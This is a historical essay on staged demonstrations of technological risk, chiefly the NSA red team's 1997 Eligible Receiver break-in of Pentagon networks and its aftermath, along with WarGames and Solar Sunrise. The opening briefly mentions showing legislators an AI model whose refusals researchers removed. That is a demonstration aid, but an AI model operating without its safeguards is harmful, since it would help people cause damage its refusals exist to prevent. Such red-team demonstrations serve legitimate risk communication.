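# Staged demonstrations as a way to persuade leaders of new technological risks: from Eligible Receiver to AI

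## What a staged demonstration is, and the warnings that failed before 1997

A staged demonstration is a planned event in which people show decision-makers a danger by acting it out under rules set beforehand. Specialists who spot a new technological risk early have often used such events to persuade officials who could act on it. They have broken into their own military's networks with permission and, more recently, let legislators question an artificial intelligence (AI) model that no longer refuses harmful requests. The classic example is Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise held in June 1997. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, broke into Department of Defense computers and alarmed officials who had paid little attention to the risk.

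The problem behind these events is unequal knowledge. Engineers and intelligence officers deal with the danger every day, while the people who control budgets and issue orders hear about it in one briefing among many, when it has done no harm they can see and they have visible problems to fund first. Often a disaster persuades them. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible, harmful event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. The organisers of a demonstration try to get some of that effect without the harm, but they lose some credibility because the audience knows, at least afterwards, that somebody arranged what happened.

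Organisers have four main ways of staging a danger, which differ in how much of it is real:

- A live exercise uses working systems. A red team, which is a group with authority to play the attacker against its own side, tries to get in, and the defenders, or blue team, respond. In a no-notice exercise the organisers do not tell the staff of those systems that it is happening.
- A tabletop exercise is a discussion. Players respond to an invented crisis, and nobody attacks anything real.
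- In a laboratory test, engineers attack a single machine or a copy of a system under controlled conditions and bring officials the result.
- In a hands-on session the official tries the dangerous thing personally, for instance by typing questions into an AI model whose refusals researchers have removed.

A live exercise is the hardest to dismiss, since the systems that failed are the audience's own, but it needs legal permission and can disrupt real work. A tabletop exercise costs little and can include catastrophes that nobody would dare to stage, but the author of the scenario decides what the attackers can do, so a sceptic can always attribute the result to the script. Sceptics of a laboratory test can question whether conditions in the field match those in the laboratory. A hands-on session gives the official a first-hand memory, though the presenter has usually picked the equipment.

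How strongly people react to a demonstration is separate from what it achieves. Attention is the easiest result to get, as when an official asks questions, tells colleagues or orders a study, but it also fades fastest. A demonstration can also lead to a named person being put in charge, who is accountable if the problem stays unsolved, to money or a new organisation, or to a rule that people must follow whether or not they share the worry. A post, budget, office or rule counts as lasting change only if it outlives the first reaction.

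### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

Willis Ware gave an early warning about computer security. He headed the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank that did much of its work for the Air Force. In April 1967, when the Defense Department was about to build the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, Ware pointed out in a conference paper that computers in locked rooms had been safe because nobody outside could reach them. On a shared network, a skilled intruder who got into one part could move through the rest, and if contractors kept secret and ordinary files on the same machine, the intruder could reach the secret ones too. According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, the ARPANET's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, begged his superior not to load the project with a security requirement.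 Roberts compared it to requiring the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. He also thought the Russians were decades away from anything similar. Kaplan grants that he was right about this, but during those decades the networks spread with no provision for security.

Ware's concern reached President Ronald Reagan through the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into the main computer of NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had doubted that a military computer would answer an outside telephone line, so they asked Ware. He told them that some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed what followed from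 interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The next Wednesday, at a meeting with advisers and members of Congress about nuclear arms, he described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought.

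Fifteen months of memos and studies led to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), set up a steering group of cabinet members led by the national security adviser and, below it, a committee led by an assistant secretary of defense. It also made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the security of government computers and telecommunications, with power to approve all standards and equipment.

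How much of this the film caused is debatable. The timing supports Kaplan's account, because the CIA's archive holds a version of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), dated September 1983, three months after the screening. But Vessey could answer within a week only because he passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the NSA and a former NSA analyst, who knew what American eavesdroppers were doing to Soviet networks and assumed that the Soviets could do the same. Latham then drafted the directive and gave his old agency the central role. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quotes an internal memo in which a special assistant to the NSA's director wrote that the agency "engineered" the directive through the Reagan administration. NSDD-145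 also replaced an older presidential directive on protecting telecommunications, so it was not entirely new.

People who were at Camp David remember a less tidy story. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the White House press aide Mark Weinberg recalled that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether such a thing could happen. Weinberg denied that films changed the president's policies, but he was speaking of nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, not computers. In the same piece, Lasker, whose parents had often had the Reagans to dinner, said that he had arranged the screening himself through the First Lady's office. The film most likely made the president curious about the question, which obliged others to answer it, and people inside the government already had an answer.

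*WarGames* was fiction made to sell tickets, so it doesn't meet the definition of a staged demonstration. Judged by the same results, however, it did remarkably well at first. It got the president's attention, and the directive that followed named a responsible official and created a committee. The film also played a part in legislation. The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston told MEL Magazine that members of Congress watched clips from it in committee hearings on the first federal anti-hacking provisions, forerunners of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

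The part about the NSA did not last in its original form. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, objected to giving an intelligence agency any such role at home. The directive offered private companies only encouragement, advice and, "where appropriate", assistance, and it barred officials from inspecting another department's facilities without the consent of its head. Kaplan goes further than the text when he writes that Latham's language would have put every computer in America, including business and personal ones, under NSA oversight. But the policy's reach was growing. In October 1986 the new Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), and EPIC describes a second directive, from the national security adviser John Poindexter, that extended the NSA's authority to computers outside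 the government.

Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology responsible for civilian agencies' unclassified computers and limited the NSA to technical assistance with them. The quarrel was mostly about who should be in charge. That February, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, had compared the bill with NSDD-145 and found that the directive already addressed much of the bill's underlying purpose (*The Computer Security Act of 1987*, 1987).

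The Act left military systems alone, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon did so little to secure its own. A revised version of the directive survived as National Security Directive 42 of July 1990, and the National Security Council (1992) later released part of its text. In 1997, NSA lawyers relied on it to show that the agency could lawfully attack military networks as a test. But in Kaplan's account, the issue disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years, and when it returned, senior officials had either forgotten NSDD-145 or never heard of it.

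### The test attacks of 1992 to 1996

Meanwhile, the Pentagon had begun to measure the problem. In 1992 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which ran much of the department's communications, started a programme in which its staff tried to break into military computers over the internet. They used techniques that anyone could find online and targeted security flaws that DISA had already warned the services about. GAO published the results in *Information Security* in May 1996.

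| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Test attacks since 1992 | 38,000 | |
| Successful | about 24,700 | 65% |
| Detected by the target | 988 | 4% |
| Reported to DISA | 267 | 27% |

Each percentage is a share of the previous line. Target organisations noticed 4% of the successful break-ins and reported 27% of the ones they noticed. That makes 267 reports for some 24,700 successful intrusions, or about one in 93. GAO wrote "1 in 150 successful attacks", which does not follow from its numbers. Dividing all 38,000 attempts by 267 gives one in 142, so the auditors seem to have added the word "successful" by mistake. Elsewhere the report gives the ratio for attacks in general, which fits the numbers. Internet Scout's notice of the report's release, *United States Dept of Defense Security Measures*, gives one in 500. At any of these ratios, headquarters would have learned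 of very few of the attacks.

These results may not have represented the whole department, because DISA tested an installation only when the installation asked. It tested some sites several times and most not at all, and by March 1996 it had covered less than 1% of the department's systems. The Air Force, which ran its own tests, found that its units did better at detecting and reacting. However, the DISA staff used well-known security holes, so an intruder with secret methods should have done at least as well.

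The 65% was the share of attempts that succeeded, but it was soon misread as a share of systems. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, published a study in November 1996. *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Information Warfare-Defense* (Andrews, 1996) presented the DISA tests as proof that at least 65% of the department's unclassified systems were vulnerable. The published figures do not support any claim about the share of systems. GAO also relied heavily on an estimate of 250,000 real attacks in 1995, which critics later disputed. The danger was still real, but this loose use of numbers gave skeptics something to challenge.

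### Why few senior officers acted

Real intruders, as well as testers, got into military systems. In March and April 1994 two hackers, one British and the other never caught, broke into the Air Force's Rome Laboratory in New York State more than 150 times. They controlled its support systems for days, copied research on the orders that commanders send to pilots in wartime, and went on from there to other military and NASA sites. The Air Force did not know for at least three days. GAO told a Senate subcommittee that the first person to suspect a break-in was an administrator who noticed a file on her system that should not have been there.

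The case was a weak focusing event. The Air Force put the cost at a little over $500,000, and its investigators wrote that they had "only the intruders to thank" for the absence of lasting damage. The stolen research was still on the laboratory's computers, and because nobody found the second hacker, nobody could say what he had done with his copy. Commanders of other installations had even less evidence of the risk. The test results suggest that a commander whose network had suffered twenty-five break-ins would have heard of only one. Because most intrusions went undetected, people did not see the evidence that might have persuaded them to pay for detection.

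The Air Force was in the best position to see the threat. Its Information Warfare Center in San Antonio, Texas, had an emergency response team from 1993. Kaplan writes that technicians there kept finding hackers in military networks and worked out ways to counter them, but few senior officers noticed or cared. *Dark Territory*, his book, relies on many interviews with unnamed people, and Davis (2016) observed in a review that a reader ultimately either trusts him or does not. On this point, GAO auditors provided independent support. They concluded that top managers in many parts of the department did not treat computer security as a priority, and they had evidence from staffing and funding. When the Navy created its own information warfare centre in 1995, the organisers asked for 30 positions and got 3. Few of the Army's roughly 4,000 system administrators had any formal security training,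 and the Army was developing a course for them but had no funds to teach it. Of 709 Air Force administrators who answered a survey question, 325 did not know the procedure for reporting an incident.

The Defense Department had at least 45 policy documents on computer security, many written before computers were networked, and none required a unit to report an attack, repair a known flaw or assess the damage. When DISA finished a test, it briefed the system and security staff of the installation that had requested it. Those people often handled security as a side duty and had little or no budget. An officer senior enough to order repairs could spend a whole career without hearing of a test, and any results he did hear about concerned another base.

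Money and secrecy made inaction easier to defend. The NSA's encryption card for desktop computers cost about $300 per machine with its equipment, and the department had more than two million machines, so equipping them all would have cost over $600 million and solved only part of the problem. Most of the known intrusions were into unclassified systems, while war plans sat on isolated or encrypted ones, so a general could tell himself that the important things were safe. The Defense Science Board's task force disputed this, because many classified systems drew on unclassified data that nobody checked. The argument was sound, but technical arguments did poorly with this audience. John Hamre, who controlled the Pentagon's budget until mid-1997, complained that an NSA briefing on the subject gave him a headache. Foreign governments also used much of the same hardware and software, and by Kaplan's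 account, the NSA's own managers around 1980 were reluctant to repair flaws that helped them spy.

Leaders had taken some action on these risks. The Defense Department had a formal programme for defensive information warfare from December 1992, and in July 1996 President Clinton created a commission on threats to critical infrastructure such as power and telecommunications. Defense officials told GAO in May 1996 that they broadly agreed with its findings. But according to GAO's later record of the department's response, the instruction that made incident reporting and repairs compulsory is dated August 1997, fifteen months after the report. The task force's chairman, Duane Andrews, noted in his covering letter that this was the third year running in which the Board had made similar recommendations. The new list had more than 50 items and would cost about $3 billion over five years. The task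 force asked first for a single accountable official, and its other requests included a permanent red team. It thought the biggest obstacle would probably be "the difficulty in convincing people" to examine how far their work depended on information services outside their control.

Others had already tried to convince them by staging the danger. Between January and June 1995, RAND ran a series of tabletop exercises called "The Day After..." for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry as players. In the scenario, set in 2000, cash machines in Georgia credited and debited thousands of dollars at random, a sabotaged railway computer sent a freight train into the path of a high-speed passenger train in Maryland, and Cairo lost power. An attack on computers at most US military bases followed. The players learned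 that the country had no warning system that could tell such an attack from a run of accidents. But a scenario writer had made up the events, and the exercise was meant partly to find out whether they were plausible.

Live attacks had also taken place on a small scale. Kenneth Minihan, who had commanded the Air Force centre in San Antonio before he became director of the NSA in 1996, had heard of war games in which hackers attacked the networks of a single battalion or air wing, and had been told that the hackers always won. The officers who lost those games commanded units of that size and had no say in what the Pentagon spent on its networks.

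## How Eligible Receiver was staged and presented in 1997

Minihan wanted to stage the same kind of attack against the Defense Department's leaders. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, already held a yearly exercise called Eligible Receiver, and he proposed that the next one include a real break-in. The defensive side of the NSA had a red team that could carry it out. The team worked in an office building twenty minutes from headquarters and spent most of its time looking for flaws that could let an attacker into equipment meant for the department.

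### Permission and the rule about tools

Getting permission took him a year, Kaplan writes, mainly because the Pentagon's general counsel doubted that anyone could lawfully break into military computers, even to test them. The NSA's lawyers relied on National Security Directive 42, which required the secretary of defense's written consent. William Perry, who left that post in January 1997, signed the form. Richard Marshall, an NSA lawyer who worked on the plan, told Security Magazine twenty years later that he also had to win over Attorney General Janet Reno. He assured her and the general counsels that the exercise would not bring down the internet, break American or international law, or reveal the agency's methods. Once the exercise began, Marshall had to approve every step the team took.

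These approvals also helped in the later argument, because an official who distrusted the NSA could hardly call the attack the agency's stunt. A secretary of defense had consented to it, and General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had authorised it.

The lawyers' one condition was that the team do without its secret equipment and use only what anyone could buy. According to Hamre's *Speech to Fortune 500 Chief Information Officers Forum* (1998), the attackers got enough money to go to a computer shop and could run only software they had downloaded from hacker websites or written themselves. Given Marshall's promise about the agency's methods, the condition was probably meant to protect NSA secrets. It also removed the most obvious excuse, that only the NSA could carry out such an attack.

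It did not remove that excuse entirely. The NSA specialists tested military equipment for a living and could write programs that not every hobbyist would have. Two NSA liaison officers, one in the Pentagon and one at a Pacific Command site in Hawaii, also searched bins and dumpsters for passwords, which a hacker in Pyongyang could not have done without an agent in the building. The team was therefore a better stand-in for a competent foreign intelligence service than for a group of amateurs. Minihan (1998) made roughly that claim in his testimony to a Senate committee, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, saying that "a moderately sophisticated adversary" could do considerable damage with fewer than thirty people and very little money. His figure agrees with Kaplan's count of 25 for the team, while Hamre's "30, 35" was plainly a rough estimate.

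### Preparation and secrecy

The team spent three to four months studying the military's networks and deciding which computers to attack and how. Kaplan counts this period from 16 February 1997, when he says Shalikashvili authorised the exercise in Instruction 3510.01. That date is doubtful, because the same instruction is dated 4 April 1994 in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a mostly redacted set of briefing slides. The instruction governed no-notice exercises in general, so Kaplan may have meant a later edition.

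The slides list modest aims for the exercise: practising crisis planning, command relationships, communications and dealings with other federal agencies. Minihan told the Senate that it was the first large exercise to test how the department would work with the rest of the government during an attack on the country's information networks. Neither account of the aims included persuading anybody. But besides testing the Joint Staff's procedures, the exercise gave Minihan a live attack whose results senior people would have to hear about.

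Shalikashvili ordered that only those who carried out or monitored the attack should know about it. At the NSA, this meant the red team, a few top officials and Marshall. Marshall's odd hours and heavy use of an encrypted phone soon made the agency's security staff suspect him of spying. A superior told him about the investigation and explained that one security officer knew about the exercise. That officer had orders to keep up the pretence in front of his colleagues until it was over.

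The exercise was kept secret because defenders who expected an attack would have changed their passwords and watched their screens. Without a warning, they behaved as they would have on any other day, and nobody could say afterwards that they had played along. But surviving documents suggest that the secrecy had limits. At 10 a.m. on 9 June, the Joint Staff opened a crisis team in the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon facility that would transmit the president's orders in wartime. It announced this in a message, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation for Exercise Eligible Receiver 97-1* (1997). The message went to the service chiefs, the regional commanders (including the one in Hawaii), the CIA and the State Department, and its subject line included the words "no-notice interoperability exercise". The next day, in a Joint Chiefs of Staff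 memo of the same title (1997), the Joint Staff asked twelve agencies and offices, including the FBI, the Justice Department and the disaster agency FEMA, for a contact who could be reached around the clock.

The main headquarters knew from the first day that an exercise had started, but the announcement did not mention computers. In Frontline's *John Hamre* (2003), an interview for a television documentary, Hamre said that for the first three days nobody believed they were under cyber attack, and that the "game players" did not know what was going on. Most likely, people in the command posts knew somebody was testing them but did not know how, while most of the staff who ran the computers had no warning.

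### What was real and what was played

Kaplan describes a scenario in three phases but recounts only two of them. The third came to light in August 2018, when Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, published a batch of exercise papers for the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that collects declassified documents. Michael Sare, the Navy captain who had led the red team, had obtained their release through a freedom-of-information request. The whole exercise mixed live attack with fiction:

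| Part of the exercise | How the organisers staged it |
|---|---|
| Attacks on power grids and 911 emergency lines in eight American cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu | Tabletop game |
| Attacks on telephones, fax machines and computers at Pacific Command, the Pentagon and other defence sites | Live break-ins and disruption by the red team |
| Raids on satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages | Written reports to the players, as far as the papers show |
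| Hijacking of the ship *National Pride* | Uncertain: either role-players at sea or written reports |

In the scenario, North Korea and Iran, helped in some of the papers by Cuba, wanted to force Washington to lift sanctions. The first attacks were on cities, including Norfolk, Tampa, Colorado Springs, St. Louis and Fayetteville. Each had a major military headquarters in or near it, so the imaginary blackouts would have hit the armed forces as well as civilians. This part of the exercise drew on recent analyses of how easily someone could disrupt the power grid or overload the 911 lines. According to Security Magazine, the organisers used it to create events for the live part.

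The team did not switch off any power. Hamre told company executives in 1998 that the Pentagon had not let the team take down the grid but had "made them prove that they knew how to do it". When Frontline asked him about this five years later, he guessed that they had only "laid out a theoretical argument". *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) reported that the electricity companies were not included. Critics later concentrated on the power grid phase.

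The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *J-5 Tasking* (1997), a one-page message of 10 June, told players in the staff's planning directorate, J-5, that the country had suffered more than a dozen electronic attacks on power systems in a few days, as well as the raids on the two satellite sites. It asked what the government should do to Iran, North Korea and Cuba, individually, if it could link them to the attacks within hours. The planners had until 14:45 that day to fit political, economic, military and information-warfare options onto one slide.

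The scenario made that link hard to establish. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Pride Update*, intelligence officers reported that the hijacking looked like the work of North Korean naval commandos, but that the presence on board of two men called Vahid and Asadi pointed to Iran. A fuller text of the update also places Vahid at an electric plant. The analysts thought a state was probably behind the attacks but had "no direct evidence" of it.

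It is unclear whether anyone boarded a ship. Martelle writes that participants playing North Korean commandos carried out a real-world hijacking at sea, but his list of documents describes the events on the slides as entirely fictional. Hackcurio, a website about hacking videos, mentions a mock hijacking in a separate operation that is still classified. The slides can't be used to tell whether anyone boarded a ship, because the players would have received the same updates whether or not anyone did.

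The fiction made a few stolen passwords seem much more serious, because North Korea might be about to attack. It also made the results harder to interpret. A careful sceptic could dismiss the invented blackouts and hostages but would still have to explain the break-ins. But people who heard about "the exercise" as a single event could easily believe the scripted parts as readily as the live ones. Hamre came close to doing this in 1998, when he described the attack on the department and then immediately said that the whole country was vulnerable.

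Some participants thought the script had been too narrow. Major General Michael Byron of the Marine Corps, the deputy head of J-5, complained afterwards that the exercise was "tailored" for intelligence officers to collect information and for the operations and communications staffs to work out tactical responses. Byron wrote in *Observation Report* that when his directorate tried to explain the wider policy implications of such an attack, others dismissed the point as irrelevant to the exercise. Only four of his officers were extensively involved. The design was much better at exposing weak defences than at helping anyone decide how the United States should respond to a country that exploited them.

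### Four days in June

The live attack began on Monday 9 June. The organisers had set aside two weeks for the exercise, with another two in reserve, but the red team needed only four days. It got into the National Military Command Center on the first day, and most of the officers who ran the servers there did not notice.

Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, told Sobczak that when a red team wins too quickly, organisers often restart the exercise with tighter limits on the attackers so that everyone else can continue training. He thought this reasonable, but it means the final report may not show how much damage the attackers could have done. In Eligible Receiver, network attack was the subject of the exercise, and the quick defeat became its main finding.

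Most of the methods were simple. Many computers had no password, and others had "password" or "12345". To cut off an office, the team disabled every line except the fax and then called the fax number repeatedly. The intelligence directorate of the Joint Staff was the hardest target. A team member phoned and said he worked for the Pentagon's computer department and needed to reset the passwords, and the person who answered gave him the current one. New equipment would not have prevented this, and the victims could not blame the NSA's superior technology, because the caller used no technical skill.

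On most systems the attackers left only a marker to show they had been there. On others they read and altered messages, sent false emails, deleted files and reformatted hard drives. Officers found that their phones were dead or that their messages had arrived with different wording. The red team intercepted an email in which one officer told his commander that he did not trust his command-and-control systems. For a military audience, this loss of trust was probably worse than the stolen passwords, because commanders who doubt their orders and reports cannot fight well even if their computers work.

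Accounts of the scale of the break-in seem to conflict. Kaplan writes that the team penetrated the entire defence establishment's network. Security Magazine reports that it had root access, meaning complete control, to more than 35 government networks. Hamre told Frontline that the team's success was "only one-tenth of 1 percent". He did not say what he was counting, but it cannot have been what the earlier DISA tests counted, because most of those attacks succeeded. The statements are compatible if he meant every machine or account that the team tried. He explained that an intruder who gains full control of one point in a network can usually get into the rest. Kaplan's claim should therefore mean that the team could go wherever it tried to go in the network, not that it took over every computer.

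The attackers also said they had held back. In an after-action video that the government later released in part, Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said the team had used about 30% of what it could have. No outsider seems to have checked this figure, and a red team has good reason to claim it could have done more damage.

The Joint Staff's briefing slides are better evidence because officers wrote them within weeks, for colleagues who could check them. They date from about the beginning of July 1997, when damaged systems were still being restored. The NSA had given DISA 80% of its list of vulnerabilities and expected to finish the rest by 1 August. Specialists had planned visits or technical briefings between 23 June and 3 July at Pacific Command, Special Operations Command, the National Military Command Center, the military's space and transport commands and its supply agency.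 These sites include the two most important targets in Kaplan's account, though a visit does not prove a break-in. Sobczak wrote that full restoration took months. The legible parts of the slides show only that it took more than three weeks, which is still a long time to recover from a four-day exercise.

Kaplan credits just one person in the department with an effective response. A technical officer in a Marine unit in the Pacific saw that his server was behaving strangely and disconnected it on his own initiative. According to the *National Pride* slides, analysts also noticed warning signs. They had a list of 150 signs of information warfare and counted 25 as active. Ten of those concerned computer networks, including denial-of-service attacks and the possession of passwords to American systems. The analysts judged that there was a significant danger of a large attack. The slides are undated,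 and some of the signs may have come from the script. Still, part of the headquarters staff seems to have understood the situation while the people running the computers did not, and nobody had established how one group should alert the other.

While inside the military's networks, the red team also found intruders who were not part of the exercise and traced them to French internet addresses. Kaplan calls them foreign spies, but the addresses alone do not prove that they worked for France or any other government, since hackers often route attacks through machines in other countries. Whoever they were, their presence made it hard to argue that the threat was hypothetical. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director at the time, told Security Magazine that most people reacted with disbelief and that the discovery was important in getting better defences built. In Kaplan's account, only a handful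 of officials heard about it, in which case the strongest evidence in the whole affair did little to persuade the wider audience.

### The briefing that won over Hamre

John Hamre was hard for the NSA to convince. He had worked on defence budgets at the Congressional Budget Office and for the Senate Armed Services Committee in the 1980s, and had come to see the agency as secretive and evasive, neither quite military nor quite intelligence, and able to avoid the rules for both. As the Pentagon's comptroller he targeted its secret budget in particular. A few weeks before the exercise, Minihan gave him the NSA briefing that left him with a headache, and asked for more money. Hamre must have felt that an agency he distrusted was asking him to fund a fight against a danger he could not see, in language he could not follow. At the end of July he became deputy secretary of defense, the department's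 second-ranking official.

The generals had their own reasons for indifference. Slayton (2021) describes a military culture that treated computing, communications and intelligence as support for warfighting and ranked them below it. In that culture, an expert who told a combat unit to repair its network was a subordinate giving orders to superiors.

Kaplan places the decisive briefing a few weeks after the exercise, when Hamre was already in his new post, so it cannot have taken place before the end of July. According to the Joint Staff's slides, the regional commanders had by then already heard the results on 25 June, a presidential commission on infrastructure on 26 June and the armed services on 2 July, and the secretary of defense was due to hear them on 3 July. Yet Kaplan writes that everyone in the room was stunned. Perhaps some of them had missed the earlier briefings, or perhaps Sare's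 evidence went further than those briefings had.

The first speaker was John Campbell, an Air Force brigadier general on the Joint Staff. He was a good choice because he did not work for the NSA and his own office was responsible for the military's response to serious computer incidents. When he said the department was completely unprepared, he was criticising arrangements he was part of. He reported that few officers had realised an attack was under way, and those who had did not know what to do. The department had never issued guidelines for such a case or set up a chain of command.

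Sare spoke next. He brought photographs of password lists that his team had found in the rubbish, and tape recordings of officers reading their passwords out to strangers on the telephone. A recording of a colleague's voice was much harder to dispute than Campbell's summary, which a listener could have dismissed as exaggeration or challenged over the meaning of "penetrated". The exhibits also needed no technical explanation, which mattered because Hamre had found Minihan's earlier briefing too detailed and given up on it.

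Sare's draft of the presentation mentioned that the team had cracked the password of Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Minihan read the draft beforehand and told him to take the line out, saying, "No need to piss off a four-star." It would have been the most memorable fact in the presentation and, on its face, the best proof that rank gave no protection. But Shalikashvili had authorised the exercise, and Minihan needed the support of men like him for any next steps. If the chairman had felt humiliated, the discussion could easily have turned to the NSA's conduct. The audience therefore saw only selected evidence, though in this case the omission made the results look less bad than they were.

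Nearly all of this account comes from participants who had an interest in how the story was told. Minihan wanted a bigger budget. Campbell went on to command the first organisation the Pentagon set up in response. Sare and Abernethy spent years pressing the government to release the records because they wanted to use the exercise as a public lesson. Kaplan's book is the main source for the scene in the briefing room, and later writers have relied heavily on it. Security Magazine printed new interviews with Marshall and Crowell, but its summary of the results follows Kaplan almost word for word, so it does not independently confirm them.

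Hamre's own statements support the outline. A year after the exercise he publicly called the results "startling", and in 2003 he told Frontline that it had been a "very searing experience", though more theoretical than the real intrusions that followed. He also remembered that the attackers' messages had appeared on the department's computers. His general view was that people do nothing about computer security until they suffer a failure themselves. His statements don't confirm the details of the meeting, but they leave little doubt that he went from not caring about computer security in the spring of 1997 to caring about it a great deal by the summer of 1998.

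In Kaplan's account, Hamre responded to the briefing by asking the generals and colonels which of them was in charge of fixing the problem, and no one could answer because no one was in charge. Papers from the time make this plausible. The Joint Staff's list of remaining tasks included assigning responsibilities, and Byron had reported that it was hard to tell a series of crimes from an attack on the country, which left open whether the police or the military should respond. Hamre did not need to understand the technology to ask his question, and unlike the officers who had lost the earlier war games, he was senior enough to put someone in charge.

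## What changed after Eligible Receiver, and how much the exercise caused

Hamre's question about who was in charge had no official answer until the Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense began work on 30 December 1998, more than eighteen months after the red team finished. In the meantime, teenagers broke into military computers, and the armed services argued for a year about who could give orders to whom.

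### The first eight months

Campbell's office on the Joint Staff spent a few weeks collecting observations from the exercise and then briefed Peter Pace, the general who directed operations there. *What Is a Cyber Warrior* (2021), a history of the American military's computer specialists, includes Campbell's recollection of the meeting. The recommendations concerned organisations that "were scattered all over the map", and none could take responsibility for the others. Pace ended the meeting early and sent the briefers away to work out who should lead the repairs.

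By November 1997, each service's senior operations officers were considering whether to enlarge a small response cell on the Joint Staff or give the work to an existing command, to DISA or to the NSA. Campbell remembered that the services did not want any outside agency telling them how to run their networks, and that giving the job to a support agency such as DISA or the NSA was "a non-starter". He and his colleagues eventually concluded that they needed a new task force under a military commander, but nobody had created one by the end of January 1998.

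Martelle writes that the exercise informed the Marsh Report, which the presidential commission on critical infrastructure published in the autumn of 1997, a few months after its briefing on the exercise. This is plausible, since the invented attacks on power and telephones fell within the commission's subject. But the commission was set up eleven months before the exercise, and Martelle names no finding or recommendation that came from it.

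Martelle also credits Eligible Receiver with speeding up plans for INFOCON, a scale of alert levels for computer networks modelled on DEFCON, the military's readiness scale. That idea was older too. In *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), a published Atlantic Council panel of former commanders, the retired Air Force colonel Walter Rhoads said that his unit had first used INFOCON in an exercise in February 1996. The Air Force had set up the unit, the 609th Information Warfare Squadron, in 1995 to attack and defend networks.

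On 30 January 1998, Hamre approved a Defense-wide Information Assurance Program to plan and budget for computer security across the department. GAO's *DOD Information Security* (1999) traces the programme to recommendations its auditors made in September 1996, before Eligible Receiver, although the timing of the approval suggests a response to the exercise. The auditors meant those recommendations to give the department's chief information officer more power, so that post also seems to be older than the exercise. This casts doubt on Sobczak's claim that the exercise prompted the department to appoint one.

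### Solar Sunrise

Two days after Hamre's approval, intruders began breaking into unclassified military computers. On 3 February, monitors at the Air Force's centre in San Antonio noticed a break-in at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise because the intruders were using a well-known flaw in Sun Microsystems' Solaris operating system. The intruders probed a server for the flaw, used it to get in, planted a program to gather data and came back later to collect the data. By 25 February, investigators knew of at least 11 compromised defence systems, according to an FBI memo published by the National Security Archive (2023).

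The intrusions alarmed the Pentagon because they came as the United States was sending some 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf over Iraq's refusal to admit weapons inspectors. Some of the intruders' traffic also passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The breached computers held no secrets, but the military needed some of them for the logistics and accounting involved in moving forces to the Gulf.

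Hamre said in March that after about a week officials had concluded the intruders were probably hackers, though the overseas connection left some doubt. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in Cloverdale, California. On 18 March Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, an older teenager who had guided the boys.

The boys did no serious damage, but Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, reported that the department had gone to 24-hour shifts and formed a crisis team to monitor and clean its systems. Hamre spent part of March warning NATO allies that the same could happen to them. He also announced a contract with Netscape to add encryption to the web browsers of more than a million defence users, which he hoped to have working by the autumn.

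Military briefers later presented the exercise and the Solar Sunrise intrusions to the Joint Chiefs together. Their slides, the Department of Defense's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, go from the exercise to a page headed "This is Not an Exercise", and conclude that Solar Sunrise "Confirmed ELIGIBLE RECEIVER findings". The problems listed under that line include unresolved legal questions, no effective warning system, insufficient intrusion detection and the difficulty of identifying an attacker. The department had not solved these problems in the eight months since the exercise.

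Solar Sunrise confirmed only part of what the exercise had presented. It showed that outsiders with moderately sophisticated tools could get into defence computers and that the government reacted clumsily. It gave no evidence that a hostile state was planning such an attack or that anyone could black out an American city.

### The task force and its powers

By May 1998, planners were considering placing the new task force at either a joint warfare centre in San Antonio or DISA in the Washington area. The services' operations deputies preferred San Antonio. DISA's director, David Kelley, then offered the use of his agency's network monitoring centre, and the Joint Chiefs chose DISA that summer.

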